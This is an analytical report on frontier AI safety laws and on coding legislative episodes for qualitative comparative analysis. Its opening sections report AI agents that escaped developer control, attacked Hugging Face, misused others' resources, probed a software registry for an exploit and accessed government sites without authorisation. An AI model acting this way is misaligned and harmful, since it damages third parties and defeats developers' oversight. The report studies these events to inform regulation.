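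The California Attorney General's Office gives more detail in its later lawsuit, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, though no court has tested its allegations. The complaint describes a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents that lasted about two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents were escaping and misusing other people's resources. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it.

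SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the state said the incident at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The statute's definition helps explain why. Loss of control of a model, or theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury, and nobody is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but that means more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

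The definition's remaining category does not require an injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. For the escape to qualify, the state would have had to show both the deception and the increase in catastrophic risk. One could argue that the exception for evaluations did not apply, because a test of hacking skill is not designed to elicit deception.

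*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, made this request in August. New York's bill might have worked better in its earlier form, because in September 2025 its definition of a reportable incident still included some events that had not yet caused harm (Winshell, 2025, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). New York has since amended its law to resemble California's, so it may now have the same gap in which incidents must be reported.

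Herbosch and Bastians argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that the incident *was* reportable in the EU, though they warn that future ones may not be. OpenAI did report it to the AI Office. The same event thus led to a report under one law and no duty to report under another, because the legislators had defined an incident differently. No score for the strength of a regulator or the size of its fines would have predicted this difference.

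California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the start of October, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company in mid-November. The complaint's caption cites California's unfair-competition law and a provision on public nuisance, not SB 53. One reason may be that SB 53 provides for civil penalties, while the state is also asking the court to order OpenAI to remove the danger.

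California's score on enforcement depends on what a study counts. For a study of what makes governments act, it makes sense to count a state taking a frontier developer to court over safety, and California has gone further in this than any other jurisdiction. A study of whether frontier AI safety rules work is better suited to counting only enforcement of those rules, and there is no public case of that. Bonta could have brought a case on these legal grounds even if SB 53 had never passed. Mixing the two measures would credit SB 53 with a lawsuit that may have been necessary partly because SB 53 did not apply.

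### New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November. Chip Dispatch reports that a spokesperson would not say what the state would do to companies that fail to register. On the same day, Governor Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton, backed by $55 million. It will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the new state office, DIGIT, review companies' safety frameworks. This is evidence of capacity, but mostly of money and plans. Illinois has even less of a record because its law is not yet in force.

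South Korea's grace period on fines lasts until at least 22 January 2027, so a count of zero fines there is uninformative for now. Elsewhere, zero fines could mean that developers obeyed the law, that officials didn't look for violations, or that the conduct fell outside the law. To tell which explanation is right, researchers also need to know how many companies the law applied to, how many of them an authority examined, and what it found. Until the grace period ends, South Korea's enforcement score should be recorded as "not yet observable" rather than zero, because a zero would treat a promised delay as a failure.

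### Whether the thresholds reach the most capable models

A rule can affect only the models it covers. California and South Korea set their thresholds at 10^26 training operations, and the EU sets its at 10^25. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

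This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough for the law to cover a company, and "most" does not rule out one such model. But a company must publish a report with a new model only if that model is itself above the threshold. Anthropic could therefore release a leading model in California without publishing a report on it, if the model's total training computation, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, stayed below 10^26 operations. Kaplan may not have counted operations the way the statute does.

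The EU's lower threshold would still catch any of these models above 10^25, and the AI Office can designate others. Even so, a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and would fall below the EU's threshold in the third year. Developers usually spend such savings on more capable models, so the largest models may stay above the threshold while equally dangerous smaller ones fall below it. California anticipated some of this in SB 53, which directs state agencies to keep its requirements current as the technology changes, as the law firm O'Melveny notes.

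When researchers study a rule's effect, the share of the most capable models it covers matters at least as much as the number of companies. Without knowing that share, they cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation. Outsiders would have to estimate the share from training compute, which developers mostly do not disclose and which outsiders tend to overestimate, according to Kaplan.

### Whether developers do what the rules require

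Researchers began grading developers before most of these duties applied. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored the public conduct of 16 companies against promises they had made since 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17 per cent, with 11 companies scoring zero. The scores relied on public information, so some of those 11 companies may have security measures they had not disclosed.

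*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks, the kind of document that SB 53 now requires, against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent.

These scores are useful as a baseline. If someone graded the same twelve companies again in 2028 on the same criteria, the change would be informative, though it would not by itself prove that a law caused it. The scores do not measure legal compliance. A framework could meet the wording of SB 53 and still score badly with Stelling and colleagues, because the statute leaves companies to decide much of the content.

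The evidence on incident reporting is limited and unflattering. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, it did not report its agents' use of a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum, or their activity on RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers had revealed that agents targeted RubyGems in May and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said the agents had done harmless tasks there and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation.

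OpenAI formally reported one of these three incidents. The Act requires reports only of "serious incidents" without making clear how serious they must be, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers models still in testing, so one report out of three can't be read as a compliance rate of a third. Duball reports that OpenAI's models also gained unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States, so the three incidents are not a full list. The number of incidents that nobody outside the company knows about is a bigger problem. According to the California complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

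Developers have changed some practices since the summer. OpenAI lists stronger isolation for frontier research, wider monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and an alignment test that its Astra model must pass before wider use inside the company. These changes are meaningful if OpenAI carries them out. Common practice before the changes was weak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, told Congress that many frontier developers relied mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

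But within about three months, OpenAI had suffered an embarrassing breach, faced questions from Brussels and California, and notified 100 outside organisations affected by its models' behaviour. It had also joined a voluntary agreement with the White House for more internal oversight and independent audits. Almost any of these could have led OpenAI to add the new safeguards without the AI Act or SB 53.

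Better evidence would be a change that only the law explains. One example would be an internal document from before the incidents in which a company orders a new test because Article 55 of the AI Act requires it. Another would be a safeguard that a company introduced just before a legal deadline and applied only to models the law covers. Even then, it is hard to tell which jurisdiction's law caused the change, because a global developer usually runs one safety programme.

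### Why harm cannot yet be the outcome

Governments adopt these rules to prevent catastrophes, so the natural measure of success would be fewer catastrophes. There are far too few years of experience for that. Suppose that a rule has been in force for a total of *n* jurisdiction-years (two jurisdictions for three years each make six) and no catastrophe has occurred. If the chance of one in any jurisdiction-year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

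(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which the probability of a clean record, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5 per cent. This bound is about 3/*n* when *p* is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3 and that of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

With six jurisdiction-years, the bound is 3/6, or an average of one catastrophe every two years. The exact bound on the probability of at least one catastrophe in a year is 39 per cent. Six jurisdiction-years without a catastrophe would therefore not rule out a disastrous rate.

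The actual record is shorter, at 3.1 jurisdiction-years. By 5 December 2026, duties had applied for about 1.3 years in the EU and 0.9 years each in South Korea and California. The upper bound on the rate is therefore nearly one catastrophe per jurisdiction per year. New York and Illinois join in January, and the total will reach six jurisdiction-years around July 2027. Excluding a rate above one catastrophe per hundred jurisdiction-years would take about 300 jurisdiction-years, or roughly sixty years with five jurisdictions. These figures overstate the evidence, because the five regulate many of the same companies and a single failure could harm all of them at once.

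An upper bound on the rate also does not show how much the rule contributed. Suppose that the yearly risk is 2 per cent without a rule and 1 per cent with it. The probability of six years without a catastrophe would then be 89 per cent without the rule and 94 per cent with it, so a clean record would be only very weak evidence that the rule reduced the risk.

Smaller incidents are more common, but counting them can make a successful rule look like a failure, because a good reporting rule makes more of them public. If the true number fell from 100 to 50 while the share made public rose from 20 to 60 per cent, the public count would rise from 20 to 30.

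California's official figures will not solve this. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, bars the office from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The summary will also leave out events like the Hugging Face attack unless the legislature changes the definition of a critical safety incident. Ziosi and her co-authors say California still has to secure sufficient reporting of serious incidents.

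Delays in discovering and reporting incidents may be easier to interpret than the number of incidents. For each incident that becomes public, a researcher can record when it began, who found it, when the developer noticed and when an authority heard of it. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, days after it began. The public learned about RubyGems from outside researchers, about four months after the activity they described. If reporting duties and inspections improve developers' monitoring, developers should find more of their own incidents, and sooner. A few dozen cases might be enough to detect the change.

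## Choosing and coding the conditions

Politicians, scholars and lobbyists explain the record of frontier AI safety rules in different ways. Eight conditions come up often in their explanations, and each fits at least one case badly.

### Eight candidate conditions

A government has the most direct control over developers in its own territory. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) studied places that host no frontier developer and point out that these governments can neither license nor tax the companies whose models they must govern. They also summarise the view of the writer Anton Leicht, who thinks such places cannot realistically constrain frontier development and should regulate AI deployment. The European Union fits this view badly, because it hosts no frontier developer by the study's measure, yet its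 maximum fines are the heaviest of any adopter. Hosting a developer may even make a rule harder to pass, because the company can use local jobs and tax revenue to bargain.

The EU does have a market that developers would find costly to leave. Legal scholars call it the Brussels Effect when companies adopt European rules worldwide because a second version of their product would cost too much. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether this applies to AI. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and supply the fuller documentation only in Europe. The other replies that the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that customising models for each market is expensive. Either way, a large market gives a government leverage but no reason to use it. Japan, for example, has a large market, but its AI law has no penalties.

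Support from at least one leading developer splits the industry's lobby and suggests to legislators that the duties are workable. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that Illinois faced a fierce tech lobby, but without Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies backed the bill, which passed the House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate, according to the Daily Herald. Governor Pritzker, conversely, blamed the lack of a federal law on politicians "captive to special interests" (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The EU again doesn't fit the pattern, because it passed its Act without any comparable endorsement.

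A bill already in progress can save years. The European Commission published its first draft of the AI Act in April 2021. When ChatGPT appeared, the Council, which represents the member states, was a week from finalising its own version, according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. Legislators then added a section on general-purpose models to the nearly finished law. Canada also had a bill before Parliament at the time, but it never became law.

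ChatGPT is also the standard example of a shocking event. Gabriele Mazzini, the AI Act's principal drafter, says it created "enormous time pressure". Schwab and colleagues cite researchers at Chatham House who expect meaningful global coordination only after a cross-border AI crisis. Illinois passed its law without such a crisis. Its governor signed the law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had attacked the company, while the US Senate's talks on a federal bill stalled within three months after that disclosure.

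Public concern gives politicians something to gain from acting. According to Mazzini, European legislators facing an election were keen to tell voters that they were regulating AI on their behalf. The US Congress does not fit this pattern well, because the voters of California, New York and Illinois also elect members of Congress, yet Congress has passed no rule.

Technical staff matter mainly for enforcement, since officials who cannot test a model have to rely on what its developer tells them. Silicon Continent reports that EU officials already struggle to staff their AI offices. Expertise alone is not enough, however. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by AI agents across ten evaluation runs, but it has no rule to enforce. Schwab and colleagues found that governments elsewhere also set up almost every evaluation body in the study's sample without the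 power to act on its findings.

Rivalry with other powers could lead a government to hold back for fear of slowing its own companies, or to regulate early in the hope that others will copy its standards. Leicht takes the first view of the US federal government, which he says treats sovereignty over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative. In Europe, former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi has called for a pause in applying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. California is hard to reconcile with the view that rivalry discourages regulation, because it regulated AI companies even though it is home to most of the American ones competing with China's.

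Eight yes-or-no conditions form 256 combinations, which is too many for about eleven episodes. Three conditions form only eight combinations, so the example below uses hosting a developer, market size and developer support. The other five are less suitable. ChatGPT reached every jurisdiction at about the same time, so it can't by itself explain why one legislated and another did not, and public concern about AI also crosses borders. Having a bill in progress is almost part of the definition of an attempt to legislate. Technical staff belongs in a study of enforcement, and researchers can't use rivalry without first deciding whether it should make legislation more or less likely.

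### Conditions that already contain the outcome

Commentators often add a ninth condition, political will. Suppose an analyst says that Illinois passed its law because it had political will, and that Massachusetts hasn't passed one because it lacks that will. If the only evidence of will is whether a law passed, the condition will match the outcome in every case, and no case could count against it.

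Coders should score political will from evidence dated before the decision, ideally without knowing how the episode ended. A promise in the winning party's manifesto would be enough for a high score. Britain would then score high from 2024 but still have no rule, which would be evidence that political will alone is not sufficient.

Other conditions can be circular in less obvious ways. An analyst might infer that a market is too large to leave from the fact that no developer has left it. New York's oversight office exists because the state adopted a law, so the office's staff cannot help explain why the state adopted that law.

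Developer support is the most troublesome of the three conditions in the example. Amendments to the Illinois bill addressed concerns from Anthropic, among others, by clarifying who may carry out audits and how to protect proprietary information (Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Anthropic's support may therefore have resulted from the bill's content as much as it helped the bill pass. New York dropped its audit requirement after months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, and Winshell reports that California weakened SB 53 after lobbying. In all three states, the effect of a developer's backing is hard to separate from the effect of milder duties. A company may also endorse a bill because it expects the bill to pass.

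### Crisp and fuzzy scores

Calibration turns what a researcher knows about a case into a score for membership in a set. In a crisp set, a case is either in (1) or out (0). This suits a question like "did a leading developer endorse the bill?", but it gives the same score to a fine of $20,000 and a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. A fuzzy set also allows scores between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 means that the case is mostly in the set, not that it has an 80 per cent probability of being in it.

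To calibrate a fuzzy set from a measured quantity *x*, the researcher chooses three thresholds. At the threshold for full membership, *f*, a case scores 0.95. At the threshold for full non-membership, *n*, it scores 0.05. At the crossover point, *c*, it scores 0.5, which means that it is as much in the set as out of it. Ragin's usual method joins these points with an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)),

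where *z* = 3(*x* − *c*)/(*f* − *c*) above the crossover and *z* = 3(*x* − *c*)/(*c* − *n*) below it. At the two outer thresholds *z* is 3 and −3, which gives about 0.95 and 0.05.

Sun and Chen (2025), in *Destined for Balance?*, used this scheme to score how decentralised AI governance is in eight countries. They combined several indicators into one number per country and set the thresholds at 0.671, 0.137 and 0.067. France, at 0.154, gets *z* = 3 × 0.017/0.534, or about 0.1, and a score of 0.52. Brazil, at 0.119, is about as far below the 0.137 crossover as France is above it, but it scores 0.32 because the curve is steeper below the crossover, where the threshold is much closer.

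The crossover matters most, because QCA assigns a case to a row of the truth table according to which side of 0.5 its score falls on. Sun and Chen set theirs at 0.137 and give no substantive reason for it. If they had chosen 0.16, France's score would have dropped to 0.45, putting it on the other side. For income, they started from the World Bank's published boundaries between low-, middle- and high-income countries, which were not designed for studying AI governance. This is better practice, because a researcher who picks thresholds after looking at the cases can move an inconvenient case to the other side of the crossover.

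### Eleven episodes, three conditions

The crisp scores in the table below are this report's own illustration, not a published data set. They give the later steps a concrete example to work on, and another coder could reasonably disagree with many of them.

**H** is 1 if a frontier developer has its headquarters in the jurisdiction. The table mostly follows Schwab and colleagues, who count a developer as frontier only if published outside estimates indicate that it has trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

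**M** is 1 if developers cannot afford to leave the market. No company publishes the point at which it would leave, so the table uses annual economic output as a stand-in, with a cut-off of $3 trillion. New York, the largest economy below the cut-off, produces roughly $2.4 trillion, and Britain, the smallest above it, produces more than $3.5 trillion, so any cut-off between those two figures would give the same scores.

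**S** is 1 if at least one leading developer publicly backed the final bill. Where there is no known endorsement, S is 0.

The outcome is coded 1 if, by 5 December 2026, the jurisdiction had enacted binding duties on frontier developers backed by penalties. This definition has to exclude softer measures that are also called regulation. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025) cites Britain's "pro-innovation approach to AI regulation", which contains no legally binding requirements. That study also compared only features that a coder can assess without much discretion. H and the outcome mostly meet this criterion, but M and S do not.

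An asterisk marks a contested score.

| Episode | H | M | S | Adopted | Reasons for contested scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | 0* | 1 | 0* | 1 | H: France's Mistral trains general-purpose models, but below the threshold. S: leading developers signed the Code of Practice, but only after the Act had passed. |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 0 | 0 | 0* | 1* | S: no known endorsement. Adopted: the largest fine is about $20,000. |
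| California 2024, SB 1047 | 1 | 1 | 0* | 0 | S: Anthropic wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs but did not endorse the bill; Elon Musk, who runs xAI, spoke in favour. |
| California 2025, SB 53 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | None; Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote. |
| New York, RAISE Act | 0 | 0* | 1* | 1 | M: a company can hardly withdraw from one state of a national market. S: OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support only around the time of signing. |
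| Illinois, SB 315 | 0 | 0* | 1 | 1 | M: as for New York. |
| Canada, AI and Data Act | 0* | 0 | 0* | 0 | H: Cohere trains general-purpose models, but below the threshold. S: no known endorsement. |
| Japan, AI Promotion Act | 0 | 1 | 0* | 0 | S: no known endorsement. |
| United Kingdom | 0* | 1 | 0* | 0* | H: Google DeepMind is in London, but its parent company is in California. S: there is no bill to endorse. Adopted: the episode is still open. |
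| US Congress | 1 | 1 | 0* | 0* | S: there is no final bill to endorse. Adopted: the episode is open until 3 January 2027. |
| China | 1* | 1* | 0* | 0* | H: its developers are near the frontier, but outside estimates put none of their models above the threshold. M: leading American developers already do without it. S: companies there can hardly oppose the state in public. Adopted: its security assessment could count as a safety duty. |

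Twenty of the 44 scores carry an asterisk, nine of them in the S column. The S scores of 0 for Britain and Congress are the least satisfactory. S depends on support for the final bill, so an episode without one always scores 0 on both S and adoption. Part of any match between the two is therefore true by definition. A better version of S would record whether a leading developer had publicly supported binding rules in that jurisdiction before the legislature voted. A coder could apply it to Britain as well as Illinois, but would have to search company statements in ten jurisdictions and several languages.

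The low M scores for New York and Illinois also depend on treating each state alone. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes the three state laws as essentially a national framework, and no developer could realistically leave all three states at once. A coder who scored the states as a group would give each a 1. Congress's outcome score of 0 means only that no rule existed on the date of coding. Any analysis should be repeated without the two open episodes.

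### How well coders agree

One person assigned all these scores, so the table doesn't show how many a second coder would change. Studies of similar material suggest quite a few. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of how to interrupt AI agents, two coders classified AI incidents. Their agreement was 91 per cent in a preliminary screening, 80 per cent on the mechanism that stopped the system and 60 per cent on feasibility.

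Raw agreement can overstate coders' reliability when most cases belong in one category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance alone would produce. For the three decisions it was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32. Coders agreed on the first decision in 91 per cent of cases, but its kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 83 per cent agreement. Kappa can also understate reliability when most cases fall in one category, as *The Law of Stop* points out, so it is best to report both numbers.

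A language model can now serve as a cheap second coder. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no coding task from each of 14 political science studies and had three doctoral students and 13 models code the same 100 texts per task with the same instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

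| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Among the three humans | Between models and humans |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47 to 0.64 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

The ranges exclude the oldest model, which did worse. The models agreed with the humans about as well as the humans agreed with one another. On half of the tasks, agreement among the humans was poor. The students had no training or practice round, so an experienced team would probably do better. Clearer instructions also helped. On one task, a revised codebook raised agreement among the humans from about 0.27 to 0.64.

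Coding statutes is a different skill, because the answer may depend on a definition or an exception in another section. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about American states' unemployment insurance laws. The commercial tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis answered 58 and 64 per cent correctly, where answering yes every time would have scored 50. A specialised academic tool, STARA, scored 83 per cent. The researchers checked STARA's apparent mistakes and found that many were omissions by the government lawyers who had compiled the answer key over several months. Correcting for these raised STARA's score to 92 per cent. The researchers did not make the same correction for the commercial tools, so the gap between the tools is probably somewhat smaller than it appears.

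The largest attempt to code AI policy with a language model has had more trouble. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and researchers at MIT compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 classify more than 950. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* listed "governance failure" among the risks that the documents covered most. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* explains that the team later withdrew that conclusion because the model had not understood the category well enough. The Initiative also found that the model tended to credit a document with covering a risk merely because it contained governance language. A model with that tendency might well code Japan's AI law as imposing binding duties, and several copies of it could agree only because they all made the same mistake.

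Disagreement between language models may be more useful than any one model's scores. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that had divided the human coders as on texts that had not. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) compared nine formal versions of ten EU legal provisions. Language models wrote all the versions, and some of the differences between them matched disputes in the legal commentary. For a table of 44 scores, a researcher could give several models the codebook and the documents, with the outcomes removed, and use the models' disagreements to find scores that should have an asterisk but don't.

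## How qualitative comparative analysis derives combinations

The next step is to sort the eleven coded episodes into the eight rows of a truth table. H stands for hosting a frontier developer, M for a market too large to leave, and S for a leading developer's public support.

| H | M | S | Adopted | Did not adopt | Share that adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | South Korea | Canada | 1 of 2 |
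| 0 | 0 | 1 | New York, Illinois | | 2 of 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | EU | Japan, United Kingdom | 1 of 3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | | | No cases |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | | | No cases |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | | | No cases |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | | California 2024, US Congress, China | 0 of 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | California 2025 | | 1 of 1 |

Three rows are empty because no jurisdiction in the table hosts a developer and has a small market, and every jurisdiction with both a large market and a developer's support also hosts a developer. In QCA, empty rows are called logical remainders, and much of the disagreement about the method is about how to handle them.

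The two California bills are in different rows only because their scores on S differ, and SB 1047's score of 0 is contested. Without the S column, both bills would share a row with Congress and China, and only one of those four episodes ended in a law.

### Rows with opposite outcomes

Two other rows contain opposite outcomes. In one, South Korea adopted a rule and Canada did not, although they have the same three scores. In the other, the EU adopted a rule and Japan and Britain did not. QCA researchers call such rows contradictory. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner, in *Parsimony and Causality* (2015), finds the word misleading because such a row is not illogical. It shows only that the combination is not sufficient for either the outcome or its absence.

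A researcher can try to resolve a contradiction by rechecking the scores. For example, if South Korea's small fines disqualified it as an adopter, its row would be consistent. That definition of adoption would be reasonable, but a researcher who chooses it after seeing the contradiction is fitting the definition to the result. Removing Britain because its episode is still open would not resolve the other row, since the EU and Japan would still have different outcomes.

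Ragin's advice to look for a condition that the table left out is the best option when the researcher knows the cases well, but it is easy to abuse. The EU differs from Japan and Britain in dozens of ways, and adding any of them to the table would resolve the contradiction, even one as unlikely to matter as the EU's 24 official languages.

Each new condition also doubles the number of rows, because every existing row splits into one with the condition and one without it. A fourth condition would make 16 rows, and eleven episodes would leave at least five empty. All eight candidate conditions would make 256 rows, at least 245 of them empty. Long before all eight were included, each episode would probably have a row to itself, and every occupied row would then be perfectly consistent, whatever the conditions were.

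The last option is to leave the contradiction in place. Adrian Dușa, who wrote a widely used software package for QCA, describes the choices in *The Logical Minimization*, a chapter of his textbook. By default, the software treats a contradictory row as one that does not lead to the outcome. The researcher can instead set it to treat these rows as if they did. Here, the resulting formula would cover all five adoptions but also Canada, Japan and Britain, so it would be correct for only five of the eight episodes it covers. The default is better for these data, and the rest of the example uses it.

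### Consistency, coverage and PRI

Researchers need a rule for deciding when a row is consistent enough. Let *x* be a case's score for a condition or combination and *y* its score for the outcome. For a claim of sufficiency,

consistency = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *x*

coverage = Σ min(*x*, *y*) / Σ *y*

where Σ means adding up over all the cases. When all scores are 0 or 1, the numerator is simply the number of cases that have both the condition and the outcome. Three episodes had a developer's support and all three ended in a rule, so the consistency of S is 3/3 = 1. There were five adoptions in total, so its coverage is 3/5 = 0.6. The other two, in the EU and South Korea, need another explanation.

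For a claim of necessity, the denominators swap. Consistency is the share of cases with the outcome that also have the condition. Coverage is the share of cases with the condition that also have the outcome, and it shows whether the condition is trivially common. For example, four of the five adopters lack a resident frontier developer, so the absence of one has a consistency of 4/5 = 0.8. Seven episodes lack one in total, so coverage is 4/7, or about 0.57.

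The absence of a developer has a consistency of 0.8 as a necessary condition for adoption, and none of the three conditions, present or absent, has a higher one. *Using qualitative comparative analysis to uncover multiple pathways to program sustainment*, a 2022 study of programmes to prevent drug misuse among young people, used fairly typical thresholds of 0.9 for necessity and 0.8 for sufficiency. The absence of a developer falls short of the threshold for necessity because California adopted SB 53 despite having a developer.

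The minimum in the formulas matters once scores can fall between 0 and 1. If South Korea's adoption scored 0.6 because of its small fines, it would add 0.6 to both the numerator and the total for adoption. The consistency of the same necessity claim would then be 3.6/4.6, or 0.78.

Fuzzy scores also create a problem that crisp scores don't. A case can be partly in a set and partly outside it, so a combination may appear sufficient both for an outcome and for its absence. In *Analysis of sufficiency*, another chapter of his textbook, Dușa gives an example with five cases. They score 0.2, 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 and 0.6 on the condition, and each scores 0.1 higher on the outcome. The condition has a consistency of 1 for the outcome and 0.81 for its absence, and 0.81 would pass many researchers' thresholds.

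A measure called PRI, for proportional reduction in inconsistency, guards against this by subtracting the overlap from both parts of the fraction:

PRI = (Σ min(*x*, *y*) − Σ min(*x*, *y*, 1 − *y*)) / (Σ *x* − Σ min(*x*, *y*, 1 − *y*)).

In Dușa's example, the condition scores add up to 2.15 and the overlap to 1.75. The PRI for the outcome is (2.15 − 1.75)/(2.15 − 1.75) = 1, and for its absence it is (1.75 − 1.75)/(2.15 − 1.75) = 0. The condition is therefore sufficient for the outcome but not for its absence. Crisp scores have no overlap, so PRI equals consistency and adds nothing to the analysis of the eleven episodes.

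### Minimising by hand

With a threshold of 0.75, two rows lead to adoption, the one with New York and Illinois and the one with SB 53. A capital letter means a condition is present and a lowercase letter means it is absent, so the first row is h × m × S and the second is H × M × S.

QCA shortens such a list with one rule. If two combinations lead to the outcome and differ in only one condition, that condition makes no difference there and can go:

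A × B + A × b = A.

The researcher applies the rule to every possible pair, then to the shortened results, until no more can be combined. If the remaining expressions overlap, the researcher keeps the smallest set that still covers every row leading to the outcome.

Here the rule does not apply at all, because the two rows differ in both H and M. The result is the **conservative solution**, which uses only rows that contain cases:

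adoption = h × m × S + H × M × S.

The formula means that a jurisdiction adopts a rule if a leading developer supports the bill and the jurisdiction has either both a resident developer and a large market, or neither. This fits the data perfectly, but it is hard to see why a large market should help only where a developer is based.

The **parsimonious solution** lets the researcher assume any outcome for an empty row if doing so makes the formula shorter. Suppose that both of the empty rows with a developer's support would have led to adoption. Then the rule applies three times:

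h × m × S + h × M × S = h × S

H × m × S + H × M × S = H × S

h × S + H × S = S.

What remains is that a leading developer's support is sufficient for adoption.

The **intermediate solution** accepts an assumption about an empty row only if it agrees with what the researcher already believes about the conditions. A larger market gives a government more leverage, so it should not make adoption less likely. Since New York and Illinois adopted rules with small markets and a developer's support, a similar jurisdiction with a large market should do so too. That fills the row h × M × S. The other empty row, H × m × S, has a resident developer and a small market. Since hosting a developer could either help or hinder a rule, there is no good reason to assume adoption there. The rows now combine into

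adoption = h × S + M × S.

This means a developer's support is sufficient if the jurisdiction either hosts no frontier developer or has a large market. A researcher who expected hosting a developer to help would assume that regulation is effective in both empty rows, and would conclude that support alone (S) is sufficient. The intermediate solution therefore depends on a judgement about which experts could easily disagree.

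| Solution | Formula | Empty rows assumed to lead to adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | h × m × S + H × M × S | None |
| Intermediate | h × S + M × S | Large market, support, no resident developer |
| Parsimonious | S | The same row, and small market, support, resident developer |

All three solutions cover the same three episodes, so each has a consistency of 1 and a coverage of 0.6, and the data cannot show which is right. The choice matters for Britain, which has a large market and, on this coding, no resident frontier developer. If OpenAI or Anthropic backed a British bill, Britain would move into a truth-table row that now has no cases. The intermediate and parsimonious solutions predict that the bill would pass, while the conservative solution makes no prediction.

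Non-adoption has to be analysed separately from adoption. In only one row did every episode end without a rule, and that row combines a resident developer, a large market and no support from a developer. The conservative solution for non-adoption is therefore H × M × s. The parsimonious solution is H × s, which assumes that a jurisdiction with a small market would also fail. Both cover SB 1047, Congress and China, but not Canada, Japan or Britain, which share their rows with adopters. Hosting a developer is part of the explanation of failure but not of the parsimonious explanation of success, which is an example of causal asymmetry.

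### Which solution shows causes

Baumgartner argues that only the parsimonious solution can be read causally. QCA researchers generally define causes as INUS conditions. If a condition can be dropped and the rest is still sufficient, it makes no difference to the outcome and is not a cause. Suppose that every country with a high national income, strong left-wing parties and a small foreign population has good education. Adding a blond prime minister to those three conditions gives a combination that is also sufficient for good education, but the hair colour is not a cause because the other three are sufficient without it.

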